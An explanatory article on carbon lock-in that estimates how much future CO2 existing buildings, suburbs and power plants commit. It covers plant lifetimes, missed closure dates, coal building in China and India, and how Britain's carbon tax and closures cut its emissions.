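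Shallow renovation can still be the better use of a limited budget. If the thorough job costs four times as much, the same money could pay for light work on four houses and save 3.6 tonnes a year instead of 2.4. That advantage lasts only until the government wants to reduce emissions from those four houses further. If the owner of the lightly renovated house replaces the boiler with an electric heat pump after 15 years, the extra emissions stop at about 22 tonnes, plus whatever power plants emit to run the pump. The house will still need more energy than a well-insulated one.

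Good walls and windows reduce the need for heating more than the need for cooling. People, lights and appliances all give off heat, so a well-designed house can need little or no other heating even in very cold places. In hot weather, the same heat adds to the need for cooling. Seto and colleagues say that shade and insulation help only up to a point, after which even the best building needs mechanical cooling, and that much of the energy for cooling may go into removing moisture from the air. Electric air conditioners burn no fuel in the building, so a device-by-device count of emissions lists most of the resulting emissions under power plants.

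### Streets and suburbs

Street plans outlast the buildings along them. Some cities still follow layouts that are hundreds or thousands of years old. A street network is hard to change because cities usually grow in small steps, and each new house or road has to fit what is already there.

In *Unlock Carbon Dependency*, the planning researcher Stefan Siedentop uses suburbs as an example of carbon lock-in. Siedentop argues that suburbs grew from many decisions by households and firms that expected energy to stay cheap, and that heavy public spending on infrastructure made this growth possible. Residents now depend on cars, so higher fuel prices hurt them more than they hurt people who live near shops and trains. Opponents of climate policy can therefore present it as an attack on suburban or poorer households. Siedentop proposes compensation and policies suited to particular places, partly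 because earlier plans for greener cities lost support when people thought their costs were unfair.

Seto and colleagues found only a handful of studies that estimate how much CO2 a city's layout commits. One from 2011 estimated future transport emissions from the location and density of existing infrastructure, assuming that people would travel as much as before and by the same means. It found that even with ambitious efforts to clean up transport, trips on existing roads between existing buildings added substantially to committed emissions. Some of that result comes from assuming that travel habits stay the same, because people can move house, change jobs or take a new bus route even if the streets don't change.

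A city's layout affects how far people travel, and their vehicles determine how much CO2 they emit per kilometre. Suppose a suburban household drives enough to emit 4 tonnes a year, and a similar household in a compact neighbourhood drives half as far and emits 2. If both keep buying petrol cars for 60 years, the suburban household emits 120 tonnes more. If both switch to electric cars after 15 years, the difference is 30 tonnes plus the emissions from generating electricity for the extra driving. Most of the CO2 we might attribute to the street layout therefore depends on which cars people buy later.

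Roads tie people to driving much more than to petrol. Norway's sales figures support this, since buyers of new cars switched almost entirely to electric ones and drove them on the roads they already had. A compact city can even slow the switch to electric cars. They made up less than 3% of sales in Japan in 2025, and one reason the IEA gives is that many people live in apartments with limited private parking, which makes charging difficult. Charging is easier for a suburban household with a driveway, but that household will probably need more electricity because it drives further.

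## How fast does new construction fix future emissions?

Street plans take generations to form, but a country can build most of its power plants in ten or fifteen years. Suppose a country with no power plants opens ten average one-gigawatt coal plants a year for ten years and then stops. It now has 100 plants, which together emit 420 million tonnes of CO2 a year. If every plant lasts exactly 40 years, none will close for the next 30, and emissions will stay at that level. Emissions will then fall in a straight line to zero over ten years, as the plants close in the order they opened.

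When building stops, the fleet will therefore emit at its full annual rate for 30 more years, then at an average of half that rate for ten. This is equivalent to 35 years at the full rate, or 14.7 Gt. The plants emitted only 2.1 Gt during the building decade, so seven-eighths of their lifetime emissions are still to come.

A neighbouring country also has 100 coal plants, but it opened them at a steady rate over 40 years. Its average plant has 20 years left, so the fleet will emit another 8.4 Gt of CO2. If it stops building, its emissions start to fall at once, by 10.5 million tonnes a year. The two countries have the same annual emissions on the day they both stop, but the country that built quickly will emit 75% more CO2 from then on.

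### Measuring the commitment in years

Dividing a fleet's remaining commitment by its annual emissions gives how many years of emissions are left at the current rate. The table shows this figure for the estimates by Davis and Socolow (2012) and by Tong and colleagues (2018).

| Equipment | Remaining commitment | Annual emissions | Years to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power plants, 2012 | 307 Gt | 14 Gt | 22 |
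| Electricity, 2018 | 358 Gt | about 15 Gt | 24 |
| Industry, 2018 | 162 Gt | 6.2 Gt | 26 |
| All fossil-fuel equipment, 2018 | 658 Gt | 32.7 Gt | 20 |

A fleet with 40-year lives and evenly spread ages would have an average of 20 years left. Industry's figure of 26 years means that its equipment was only about 14 years old on average, weighted by emissions. The figure for all equipment is lower because it includes cars, which have shorter lives.

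This measure depends heavily on the assumed lifetime of plants. The power plants operating in 2012 would have had 14 years of emissions left with 30-year lives and 31 with 50-year lives. An error in how heavily plants are used matters less, because it affects committed and annual emissions alike and so largely cancels out. The measure also ignores the size of the fleet, so a single new plant with an assumed 40-year life scores 40.

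### Fifteen years of rapid building

Tong and colleagues found that 49% of the fossil-fuel generating capacity operating in 2018 had begun operating after 2004. If plant ages had been evenly spread over 40 years, those 14 years would have accounted for 35%. The share was 69% in India and 79% in China.

The power sector's remaining commitment rose every year from 1950 to 2012, and Davis and Socolow put its average growth at about 4% a year after 2000. This seems to conflict with the 5 Gt rise in 2012 (19 Gt of new commitments minus 14 Gt of emissions), which was less than 2% of the 307 Gt total.

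The two figures are consistent because growth was uneven. An average of 4% a year implies that the commitment was about 192 Gt in 2000 and rose by nearly 10 Gt a year. Davis and Socolow report a peak of 13.7 Gt a year in 2005–2006, during China's building boom. By 2010–2012 the worldwide rise had slowed to 7.7 Gt a year, and the rise in 2012 alone was smaller still. The same rise is also a smaller percentage of a larger total: 7.7 Gt is 4% of the 2000 commitment but 2.5% of the 2012 commitment.

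Growth in committed emissions slowed because plants built earlier in the boom were now running, and the CO2 they emitted each year was subtracted from the remaining commitment. Companies were still adding coal capacity at a rising rate, from an average of 33 GW a year in the 1990s to 66 GW in the 2000s and 89 GW in 2010–2012. If they had kept opening plants that would emit a total of 19 Gt over their lifetimes every year, the remaining commitment would have kept rising until annual emissions also reached 19 Gt, about a third above their 2012 level.

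Davis and Socolow compare countries by dividing the yearly change in remaining commitments by the year's emissions. The ratio is −1 if nobody builds new plants and existing ones close on schedule, zero if new plants add as much to commitments as existing plants emit, and positive if total commitments are growing. Between 1991 and 2011 it averaged −0.3 in the United States, 0.1 in Europe, 1.2 in India and 3.1 in China, where new power plants added about four tonnes of future emissions for every tonne that operating plants released.

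Tong and colleagues report that commitments across the whole economy grew by 9% a year between 2002 and 2014, which is hard to reconcile with the other estimates. Growth at that rate would have multiplied the total by 2.8 over the twelve years. The total was highest in 2018, at 658 Gt, so it was no more than that in 2014, and 9% growth would then put it at no more than about 234 Gt in 2002. Davis and Socolow's figures imply about 200 Gt for power plants alone in 2002. That would leave little more than 30 Gt for all the world's factories, vehicles and buildings, although transport alone accounted for 64 Gt in 2018. The rise from 496 Gt in the 2010 estimate to 658 Gt in 2018 suggests growth of a little over 3% a year, though those two studies also used different data.

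Committed emissions in the United States and Europe had been shrinking since 2006. China's fell by 7% between 2014 and 2018, while the rest of the world's kept rising. Tong and colleagues thought China's decline might be an early sign of change in its economy.

### Why the verdict changed between 2010 and 2019

In 2010, *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure* estimated the warming from existing equipment at 1.3 °C, but in 2019 Tong and colleagues found that emissions from such equipment would exceed the carbon budgets for 1.5 °C.

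Part of the difference comes from the choice of limit. Around 2010, governments' agreed goal was 2 °C, and the Paris Agreement added the aim of 1.5 °C in 2015. The conclusion did not change for 2 °C, because 658 Gt was less than half of the 1,500 Gt budget for a 50% chance of staying within that limit.

Warming of 1.3 °C left a margin of 0.2 °C below the 1.5 °C limit, or about 440 Gt of CO2 at 0.45 °C per 1,000 Gt. By 2018, emissions exceeded the same 1.5 °C limit by about 80 Gt, a change of roughly 520 Gt. The following breakdown is approximate.

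| Cause | Share of the swing |
|---|---|
| CO2 emitted from 2010 to 2017 | 320 Gt |
| Growth in the stock of equipment | 100 Gt |
| Different lifetimes and data for power plants | 60 Gt |
| Revised climate estimates and rounding | 40 Gt |

The largest item is the CO2 that people released in the meantime. Future Earth's *2014 Global Carbon Budget released* (2014) gives a 1,200 Gt budget that would last around 30 years, which implies emissions of about 40 Gt a year, or 320 Gt over eight years.

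New construction explains only part of the 162 Gt rise in committed emissions between the two studies. The 2010 study assumed that power plants last 34 to 39 years, depending on the fuel, and estimated their committed emissions at 224 Gt in 2009. Davis and Socolow assumed 40 years, used newer data and estimated 307 Gt for 2012. They found that this total was growing by 7.7 Gt a year, so their method would have given about 284 Gt for 2009, 60 Gt more than the 2010 study found for the same plants.

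The last item in the table is the least reliable. The 2010 study's 1.3 °C is rounded, which alone could introduce an error of 110 Gt in either direction. Estimates of the budget also change for reasons unrelated to emissions. Future Earth's budget for a 66% chance of staying below 2 °C was 1,200 Gt. Tong and colleagues used 1,170 Gt for the same odds, counted from 2018. The budget had fallen by only 30 Gt in about four years, while the world emitted some 160 Gt.

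### Two deadlines in 2017

Two well-known warnings gave 2017 as the year when construction would have to stop. According to the IEA's *The world is locking itself into an unsustainable energy future* (2011), existing power stations, buildings and factories had locked in four-fifths of the energy-related CO2 that the world could emit up to 2035 on a path to 2 °C of warming. Without further action, the equipment in place by 2017 would lock in all of it.

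The World Bank's *No carbon space left if world does not act now* describes the IEA's "450 Scenario" as an emissions path with a 50% chance of keeping warming within 2 °C. Staying on that path after 2017 would require every new power plant to be zero-carbon, or an equivalent dirtier one to close.

This calculation stops at 2035, so it leaves out what the equipment would emit after that and what the world could still emit without passing 2 °C. A country could therefore exceed its allowance before 2035 and make up for it with faster cuts later. The IEA expected that to be expensive, with every dollar not invested in cleaner power before 2020 requiring another $4.30 after 2020. Summaries can easily leave out the end date. Our World's *World Headed for Irreversible Climate Change*, for example, describes the whole carbon budget as "spoken for" by 2017.

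Davis and Socolow calculated that a 2013 version of the 450 Scenario allowed new gas plants to add about 2 Gt of commitments a year up to 2020, and required coal commitments to shrink through early closures or carbon capture. But companies kept building, and the gas plants that opened in 2012 alone had committed about 5 Gt. Even so, at the end of 2018, a year after the deadline, existing equipment accounted for only 44–56% of the 2 °C budgets that Tong and colleagues used. The claim that the whole budget would be gone was therefore wrong, but a comparison with the full budget cannot refute the IEA's own, narrower claim.

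Pfeiffer, Millar and colleagues set a similar deadline for power plants in *The ‘2°C capital stock’ for electricity generation* (2016), published two years before the electricity study described earlier. The "2°C capital stock" is the amount of equipment that, if it ran for its normal life, would use up the carbon budget for an even chance of staying within 2°C. To find the budget for electricity, they started with a total of 1,184 Gt from 2014 and subtracted what all other sectors would emit by 2100 in scenarios that meet the target. They then took Davis and Socolow's estimate of power plant commitments, assumed it would keep growing by 4% a year, and calculated the year it would reach the electricity budget.

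Existing plants had taken up 89% of the carbon budget for electricity by 2014, and the stock of plants would reach the limit in 2017. Any fossil-fuel plant that opened later would need carbon capture, unless owners closed other plants early or someone removed as much CO2 from the air as the new plant emitted. The 2017 date was much more sensitive to some assumptions than to others.

| Assumption | Year the limit is reached |
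|---|---|
| Central case | 2017 |
| Commitments grow by 3% a year instead of 4% | 2017 |
| Commitments stop growing | Early 2020s |
| Power plants last 30 years instead of 40 | 2023 |
| Other sectors cut emissions somewhat less | 2011 |
| Within the central group of scenarios, the one most favourable to electricity | 2024 |
| Within the same group, the one least favourable to electricity | 2006 or earlier |

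Slower construction made little difference because existing plants had already used most of the allowance. Emissions from other sectors mattered far more. If those sectors carried on as usual, even closing every fossil-fuel power plant immediately would not have given a 50% chance of limiting warming to 2 °C.

Construction turned out slower than Pfeiffer and colleagues assumed. Growth of 4% a year would have brought power plant commitments to about 388 Gt in 2018, but Tong and colleagues found 358 Gt, even though they also counted refineries and heating plants. Climate scientists' revision of the carbon budget made a larger difference. Four years of emissions should have reduced a budget of 1,184 Gt to about 1,020 Gt, but the 2018 estimate was 1,500 Gt. The revision added about 480 Gt, more than all the world's power plants were expected to emit over their remaining lives.

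Under the newer budget, the world's power plants did not reach the limit in 2017, but government action explains little of that. The calculation assumed that transport, industry and farming were already following a path to 2 °C, and global fossil-fuel emissions were still setting a record in 2025. Under the original budget, the failure to follow that path would have moved the deadline to before the paper came out. Because changing one input can shift the result by a decade or more, it is better given as a range than as a single year.

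### Replacing old coal with new gas

A new plant can lower a country's annual emissions but raise its cumulative emissions. In an example from Pfeiffer and colleagues, a one-gigawatt coal plant emits 6.1 million tonnes of CO2 a year and has ten years left, so its remaining commitment is 61 million tonnes. Replacing it with a gas plant that supplies the same electricity immediately halves annual emissions. But the gas plant will run for 40 years and emit 122 million tonnes, twice the coal plant's remaining commitment.

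Whether this is a mistake depends on what would have replaced the coal plant ten years later. If it would have been wind or solar power, building the gas plant adds 61 million tonnes. If it would have been another coal plant, 40 years of coal would have released about 245 million tonnes, and the gas plant would release half that. A gas plant that closes after 20 years emits no more than the old coal plant would have in ten. The same question applies to any new gas plant, including those planned for data centres.

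### Coal construction in 2025

China kept building coal plants after its committed emissions fell between 2014 and 2018. Its coal capacity grew by 6% in 2025, and India's grew by 3.8%.

If plants last 40 years, a fleet that adds 2.5% to its capacity each year adds one year's worth of its own emissions to its future commitments. It releases the same amount over that year, so its remaining committed emissions stay level. Faster growth raises them. China's growth added at least 2.4 years' worth, and India's at least 1.5. With the 35-year lifetime that Global Energy Monitor now uses, the figures would be 2.1 and 1.3, both still above one.

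That assumes the plants run as much as before. But coal-fired generation fell in both countries in 2025, so the average plant in each ran roughly 7% less. The table shows the estimated effect on remaining commitments if the average plant had 25 years left at the start of 2025 and none closed.

| | China | India |
|---|---|---|
| Change if plants return to their earlier running rate | +6% | +2% |
| Change if they keep running at the 2025 rate | −2% | −5% |

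The 25-year figure is a guess (the average coal plant had about 29 years left in China and 28 in India in 2018), but using 28 years for both countries gives nearly the same results. So the sign of the change depends on how much the plants run over the next few decades, which we can't determine by counting new plants. One year is also weak evidence of a trend, since weather or a slow economy can reduce demand for electricity. If demand recovers faster than wind and solar power grow, owners can run their plants more again without building new ones.

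## Have power plants lasted as long as the estimates assume?

Researchers chose the 40-year assumption after studying records of closed plants, which cover each plant's whole life. One year's output is a poor guide to how much a plant will run over its lifetime, and a count of new plants cannot show how long they will last.

For their 2010 estimate, Davis, Caldeira and Matthews used data on 4,573 retired generators. Coal units had closed at an average age of 38.6 years, gas units at 35.8 and oil units at 33.8. In 2014, Davis and Socolow used data on 5,841 generators that had closed since 1971. They found no convincing differences in lifespan by region, size or opening date, so they assumed every plant would last 40 years. But only 6% of coal units closed before they were 20, compared with 22% of gas units and 26% of oil units.

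Davis and Socolow's text gives the median age at closure as 37 years for gas, 35 for oil and 32 for coal. That order looks doubtful, because only 6% of coal units closed before age 20, so a median of 32 would mean that another 44% closed in the next twelve years. Coal units had also lasted longest in the 2010 record. If the order is wrong, 37 years is probably the median for coal. The error would not affect the estimates of committed emissions, which use 40 years for all three fuels.

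The medians are all below 40 years, which makes the assumption look slightly too long. But they cover only 5,841 generators, about 6% of those in the database. They also give a small oil generator the same weight as a large coal unit that emits a hundred times more.

### Plants that are still running

The average age at closure tends to understate how long power plants last, because it leaves out plants that have not closed yet, and the longest-lasting plants are the most likely to be missing. The error is worst in a country whose fleet has grown quickly, because few of its plants are old enough to have closed at 40 or 50 years old.

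Statisticians correct for this with survival analysis. In a hypothetical country, 40 coal plants opened 50 years ago and another 60 opened 30 years ago. So far 28 have closed: ten at age 25, nine at 35 and nine at 45. Their median age at closure is 35, but that figure leaves out the 72 plants still running. Survival analysis includes them by calculating what share of the plants that reached each age kept running.

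| Age | Plants that reached this age | Closed at this age | Share that kept going | Share of all plants expected to last longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 10 | 90% | 90% |
| 35 | 36 | 9 | 75% | 67.5% |
| 45 | 27 | 9 | 67% | 45% |

All 100 plants reached age 25. Only the older group has reached 35, and four of its 40 plants had already closed by then, which leaves 36. The 54 younger plants still running count towards the first row and then drop out, because nobody knows yet what will happen to them at 35. The last column is found by multiplying together the shares of plants that kept running at each age. This figure falls below half at age 45, so the median lifetime is 45 years, ten more than the list of closures suggests.

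The method assumes that younger plants will close at the same rates as older ones did at the same age, which may be wrong. Rode, Fischbeck and Páez (2017), in *The retirement cliff*, studied more than a century of American power plant openings and closures. They found that the average age of the fleet had risen despite continued investment, partly because companies had invested in shorter-lived equipment. Survival rates from old coal plants could therefore overstate how long newer plants will last. Rode and colleagues also point out that policy studies often assume a plant lasts for its "book life", the period over which its owner writes off its cost. That period is an accounting choice, and a plant can keep running after it ends.

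### Fifty years in the United States, 27 in China

American coal plants have lasted well beyond the 40 years that the estimates assume. According to the EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency, about 100 GW of coal capacity has closed since 2002, at an average age of 50. This average gives larger units more weight, which suits an estimate of emissions better than a simple count of units would. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, reported that the coal units still operating in September 2021 were already 45 years old on average.

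The coal plants that closed in 2025 were on average 50 years old in the United States, 47 in the European Union and 27 in China, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Boom and Bust Coal 2026*.

The Chinese figure of 27 years describes only the few plants that closed, so it does not mean that a new Chinese plant will last 27 years. Most of China's plants are young, so few were old enough to close at 47. China closed just over 10 GW in 2025, about 0.8% of its fleet of roughly 1,250 GW, whereas a fleet with evenly spread ages and 40-year lives would close 2.5% each year. The other 99% of the fleet will determine how much CO2 China's coal plants emit.

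Owners' announced closing dates are not much more reliable than an assumed lifetime. Global Energy Monitor found that nearly 70% of the coal units due to close worldwide in 2025 stayed open. In the United States, owners began the year planning to close 8.5 GW. EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025* reports that they closed 2.6 GW, the least since 2010, postponed the closure of 4.8 GW and cancelled the closure of 1.1 GW. The Global Coal Plant Tracker uses announced dates where they exist, so if owners keep missing them, it will underestimate those plants' lifetime emissions.

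Few plants closed in early 2026 either. Hummer (2026), in *New data insights*, counts 4.9 GW of coal closures worldwide in the first half of the year, the lowest half-year total since Global Energy Monitor's records began in 2015. US plant owners planned to close nearly 11 GW of capacity during 2026, 58% of it coal, but these plans may change too, according to EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026).

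Economic models have also predicted closures too early. Davis, Holladay and Sims (2021), in *Coal-Fired Power Plant Retirements in the United States*, simulated coal and electricity prices to predict when each generator would close. They expected three-quarters of American coal capacity to close within 20 years, and most of that within five. With 212 GW operating in September 2021, at least 80 GW would have to close in five years, or about 16 GW a year. In 2025, 2.6 GW closed, about a sixth of that annual rate.

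Whether a deadline means closing plants early also depends on what counts as a normal life. Georgia Tech (2020) describes Emily Grubert's study of what would happen if every fossil-fuel power plant in the United States closed by 2035. She measured the loss in capacity-years, so a one-gigawatt plant that closes five years early loses five gigawatt-years. The deadline would remove only 15% of the fleet's remaining capacity-years, because most plants would reach the end of a normal life before then. But as of 2021, owners had told the EIA they planned to close only 28% of coal capacity by 2035. They may not have decided about the rest, but if those plants would otherwise run into their sixties, a 2035 deadline would remove far more capacity-years than Grubert calculated.

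### Running less without closing

A plant that stays open can still emit less than expected if it runs less. Tong and colleagues found that changing the capacity factor by nine percentage points affects emissions about as much as changing the plant's lifetime by five years.

We can check this with their figures. Power plants and factories accounted for 519 Gt of committed emissions and ran at 53% of capacity. A nine-point change in that rate would change their emissions by about 17%, or 88 Gt. They emitted about 21 Gt a year, so running them all for five more years would add around 105 Gt. Both results are close to the range of 70 to 100 Gt that Tong and colleagues report.

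The average capacity factor of China's coal plants fell from 56% to 52% in 2025. Global Energy Monitor estimates that it could drop to 42% if companies complete every coal plant that is under construction or has a permit, and clean energy continues to meet all growth in demand. A single plant with 25 years left would emit as much at 42% as it would if it ran at 56% and closed more than six years early.

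The saving in emissions is much smaller for the country as a whole, because running a plant less reduces emissions only when something cleaner supplies the electricity instead. Coal generation fell by only 1.2% in 2025, so most of the drop in the capacity factor came from spreading nearly the same output across more plants. The projected fall to 42% would not reduce emissions, because the projection assumes that coal generation stays level while capacity grows by about a quarter.

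The European Union is a better example of cutting CO2 emissions without closing plants. Owners there kept open 69% of the coal capacity they had planned to close in 2025, but coal generation still fell by 5%, despite temporarily low wind and hydroelectric output. In the United States, coal generation rose and closures slowed, and both changes pushed plants' emissions above what was expected.

Worldwide, coal capacity grew by 3.5% in 2025 while coal generation fell by 0.6%, according to Global Energy Monitor. The average plant therefore ran about 4% less. Owners can reverse such a cut within a season if gas becomes expensive or demand rises, but once a plant is demolished, they would have to build a new one.

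### Have the estimates come true?

A full test would add up what the plants operating in a given year later emitted and compare the total with the estimate. Davis and Socolow held each plant's annual emissions constant, so their corrections for early and late closures test only the assumed lifetimes. With a 40-year lifetime, the net correction was about 6 Gt, less than 2% of what power plants had emitted by 2012.

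At the average rate used earlier, 4.2 million tonnes per gigawatt a year, the 100 GW of American coal capacity that has closed since 2002 would have emitted roughly 16.8 Gt in 40 years. The plants lasted ten years longer than that on average. If they ran as much in the extra decade as before, they emitted another 4.2 Gt, and the 40-year assumption missed a fifth of their lifetime emissions. If they ran half as much, it missed 2.1 Gt, or a ninth.

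Plants that last longer than expected may also have started running less before they turned 40, in which case the errors in assumed lifetime and running rate partly cancel. For example, a plant that runs at its normal rate for 30 years and at half that rate for another 20 emits as much as one that runs normally for 40 years and then closes. An estimate that assumed the 40-year pattern would get this plant's total emissions right, but some of them would come a decade later than expected.

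Lower running rates may be offsetting the longer lives of American power plants, but it is too early to tell how fully. Davis and Socolow estimated that the American power plants operating in 2012 would emit another 34 Gt if they lasted 40 years, or 57 Gt if they lasted 50. If they do last 50 years, their emissions will match the lower figure only if they emit about 40% less each year than the method assumes. Shearer and Davis (2020) report that annual emissions from American power plants fell by 24% between 2000 and 2018. Those emissions include plants built after 2000, so emissions from the older plants must have fallen by more than 24%. However, some of that fall came from closures, many of which the 40-year estimate already allows for.

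China matters more to the world total and is harder to test. Most of its coal plants will not reach 40 until the 2040s.

### How early would plants have to close?

*Quantifying operational lifetimes for coal power plants under the Paris goals* (Cui, Hultman and colleagues, 2019) puts the historical average lifetime of a coal plant at 46 years and calculates how long plants could run under each temperature limit. To limit warming to 2 °C, existing plants would have to close after 35 years, and companies would have to cancel all 600 GW of proposed plants. For 1.5 °C, plants would have to close after 20 years, so 94% of the 2,016 GW then operating would have to retire by 2030. If plants already under construction opened, both lifetimes would fall by five years, to 30 and 15.

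The IPCC reproduced these results in its 2022 assessment. Its caption describes the historical data as ages at retirement, so the 46-year figure may also be too low for the reason explained above. If so, the required lifetimes are even further below historical lifetimes than they appear.

Retiring 94% of 2,016 GW between 2019 and 2030 would have required about 170 GW of closures a year. Roughly 25 GW closed in 2025, with just over 10 GW in China and about 14 GW elsewhere. Companies also opened 97 GW that year, the second-highest annual total on record, after 2015. The 20-year limit can no longer be met, because most plants that opened before 2006 are still running and have exceeded it.

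China's building boom peaked in 2005 and 2006. Plants from those years would have to close in 2040 and 2041 under the 35-year limit for 2 °C, or five years earlier under the stricter limit. American and European plants have usually run 12 to 15 years past the 35-year limit. Chinese owners would therefore have to close plants much younger than owners in richer countries have, and close far more of them.

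Government pledges have covered only a small part of committed emissions. Members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, launched in 2017, promise to phase out coal plants that do not capture their CO2. *Prospects for powering past coal* (2019) estimated that the early closures they had pledged would save 1.6 Gt of CO2, equivalent to closing 38 average one-gigawatt plants ten years early. Committed emissions, evidently from coal plants alone, were 150 times larger, at about 240 Gt.

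### Have countries ever cut fossil fuels that fast?

Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*, looked for precedents in 105 countries and regions between 1960 and 2018. They found 147 cases in which fossil-fuel use had declined or governments had pledged to reduce it. They studied 43 of these cases, all from larger electricity systems, which are more comparable to the regions in climate scenarios. In half of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5 °C, coal use in Asia falls faster than in any of the 43 cases.

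The other half do have precedents, but only in countries that replaced oil with coal, gas or nuclear power because they feared for their energy supply. The IIIEE, an environmental research institute at Lund University, places these cases in Western Europe and Japan in the 1970s and 1980s, and says that the replacement was mostly nuclear power. The switches from oil to coal suggest that countries can replace a fuel quickly, but not that doing so cuts CO2.

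Vinichenko and colleagues also found that fossil-fuel use fell faster in smaller countries and where electricity demand grew more slowly. China is large, and its electricity demand is growing quickly, by 5% in 2025. New wind and solar power met 94% of that growth. If demand had stayed level, the new wind and solar power could have replaced coal, and coal generation would have fallen by much more than the 1.2% it did.

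A faster decline could still be possible, even without a precedent. The study's historical cases end in 2018, before wind and solar power reached their present scale, and in 2025 coal generation fell in both China and India even as they built more coal plants. But it fell by only 2.9% in India and 1.2% in China. At those annual rates, halving coal generation would take about 24 years in India and 57 in China.

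## What has closed plants early, and what has kept them open?

Britain cut coal from nearly 40% of its electricity in 2012 to 9% in 2016, far faster than China or India is cutting it now. National totals like these result from decisions about individual plants. An owner who cares only about money keeps a plant open as long as its revenue exceeds its avoidable cost, which is what the owner would save by closing it. Avoidable cost includes fuel, staff, upkeep, carbon charges and future repairs, but not the sunk cost of construction.

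The invented coal plant from earlier generates 3.85 million megawatt-hours a year and costs $30 per megawatt-hour to run. Suppose $22 of that is fuel and the other $8 is staff and upkeep, which come to about $31 million a year however much the plant runs. The owner sells the electricity for $35 per megawatt-hour, which brings in $135 million a year. After paying $85 million for fuel and $31 million for staff and upkeep, the owner has $19 million left. The table shows how that result would change.

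| Change | Yearly result |
|---|---|
| None | $19 million gain |
| A carbon price of $15 per tonne | $6 million loss |
| Wind and solar power lower the average electricity price by $6 | $4 million loss |
| Wind and solar power take 40% of the plant's sales | $1 million loss |
| A $120 million repair that keeps the plant going for five years | $5 million loss |
| The same repair, if it keeps the plant going for ten years | $7 million gain |

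At a carbon price of $15 per tonne, the coal plant pays about $16 per megawatt-hour. The table is based on the assumption that gas plants set the market price and raise it by $10 to cover their own carbon charge, so the coal plant's profit falls by only about $6 per megawatt-hour. On that assumption, a carbon price of about $12 would make the coal plant unprofitable. If electricity prices did not rise, $5 would be enough.

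The repair figures ignore interest, but they show why a legal deadline can close a plant before the deadline arrives: the owner has fewer years to recover the cost of the next repair. Extra income helps keep a plant open. Some governments pay plants for being available, whether or not they run. A capacity payment of this kind, at $10 million a year, would keep this plant open in all the loss-making cases.

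### Britain: old plants and a rising carbon price

Britain's last coal plant, Ratcliffe-on-Soar, ran its last shift on 30 September 2024, according to ABC News' *Britain's last coal-fired electricity plant is closing*. Carbon Brief's *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* gives coal's share of the country's electricity over the previous century.

| Year | Coal's share |
|---|---|
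| 1920 | 97% |
| 1980 | 76% |
| 1990 | 65% |
| 2000 | 32% |
| 2012 | nearly 40% |
| 2015 | 22% |
| 2016 | 9% |
| 2020 | 1.8% |
| 2023 | just over 1% |

Coal generation first fell in the 1990s, when newly privatised electricity companies built efficient gas plants. Gas was becoming cheaper and produced less of the sulphur that causes acid rain. Gas generation rose from almost nothing to nearly 150 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, where one TWh is a million megawatt-hours, and coal generation roughly halved. For more than a decade afterwards, coal generation rose and fell with the price of gas.

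Air-pollution rules started the second fall. An EU directive made owners of older plants choose between fitting pollution controls and accepting a limit on operation. According to Global Energy Monitor's *European Union Large Combustion Plant Directive*, plants without the controls could run for at most 20,000 hours after January 2008, less than 30% of the hours in the next eight years, and had to close by 2015. Like the repair in the example, the controls were a large bill that an old plant had few years left to recover.

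In April 2013 the government added a carbon tax on fuel for power plants, on top of what companies already paid for EU emission permits. The tax began at about £5 per tonne of CO2 and reached £18 two years later. Owners of plants with limited operating hours therefore had a reason to use those hours before the tax started. Modern Power Systems reports that several plants did so and shut before April 2013, and that the directive and the tax together removed 9.6 GW of capacity in 2012 and 2013. If a plant used all its permitted hours, the tax affected when it emitted CO2 more than how much it emitted.

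Leroutier (2021), in *Carbon Pricing and Power Sector Decarbonisation*, estimated the tax's effect by comparing Britain with a weighted mix of other EU countries that had similar power sectors, the same permit market and the same air-pollution rules, but not the tax. She found that the tax cut power-sector emissions by 143 to 191 million tonnes between 2013 and 2017, or 20–26% a year. Roughly a third of the lower figure came from plants that closed, a third from plants that stayed open but ran less, and a third from plants that responded differently to the air-pollution rules because they also faced a high carbon price.

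This method's estimate of the tax's effect includes the effects of anything else that changed only in Britain after 2012, so Leroutier subtracted the likely effects of three other policies, including support for renewables, to get her lower figure. She cites an earlier study that found a saving of only 26 million tonnes over 2013–2016, but that study counted just the switching from coal to gas among existing plants.

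### Dividing the credit

Credit for Britain's emissions cuts is hard to divide among their causes because each cause changes the effect of the others. Suppose that closing coal plants alone would save 30 million tonnes a year, a carbon price alone would save 25, and the two together would save 40. Adding the separate effects gives 55, which is more than the combined saving. Another method is to count how much of the 40 would be lost without each measure. That gives 15 for the closures and 10 for the carbon price, which add up to only 25.

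*The contribution of taxes, subsidies and regulations to British electricity decarbonisation* (Green and Staffell, 2021) solves this problem with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's gains among its members. The method averages each measure's contribution over every order in which the measures could be introduced. In the example, closures save 30 if they come first and 15 if they come second, so their share is 22.5. The carbon price's share is 17.5, and the two shares add up to 40.

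Green and Staffell applied this to 14 changes in the British power system between 2012 and 2019. They simulated the electricity market 16,384 times, once for every combination of changes. Annual emissions fell by 109 million tonnes over the period.

| Cause | Annual saving by 2019 |
|---|---|
| Less coal capacity and more renewable capacity | 57 million tonnes |
| Higher carbon prices and lower electricity demand | 39 million tonnes |
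| Changes in fuel prices | 11 million tonnes |
| Warmer and sunnier weather | 2 million tonnes |

No single cause dominated. Cheaper gas cut emissions by 17 million tonnes, but cheaper coal offset 6 million of that. Closing a gigawatt of coal capacity cut emissions by about 1.3 million tonnes a year, less than a third of what the average one-gigawatt coal plant emits. One reason is that gas replaced much of the lost electricity. In 2019, coal generation was 48 TWh lower and gas generation 31 TWh higher because of closures. Subtracting a closed plant's committed emissions from a national total therefore overstates the benefit if the replacement also burns fossil fuel.

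Green and Staffell found that each extra £1 per tonne on the carbon price cut emissions by about 0.65 million tonnes a year. At that rate, an £18 tax would cut about 12 million tonnes, whereas Leroutier's estimate averages 29 to 38 million. Much of the gap is probably because Green and Staffell count plant closures as a separate cause, while Leroutier includes the closures the tax caused in its effect.

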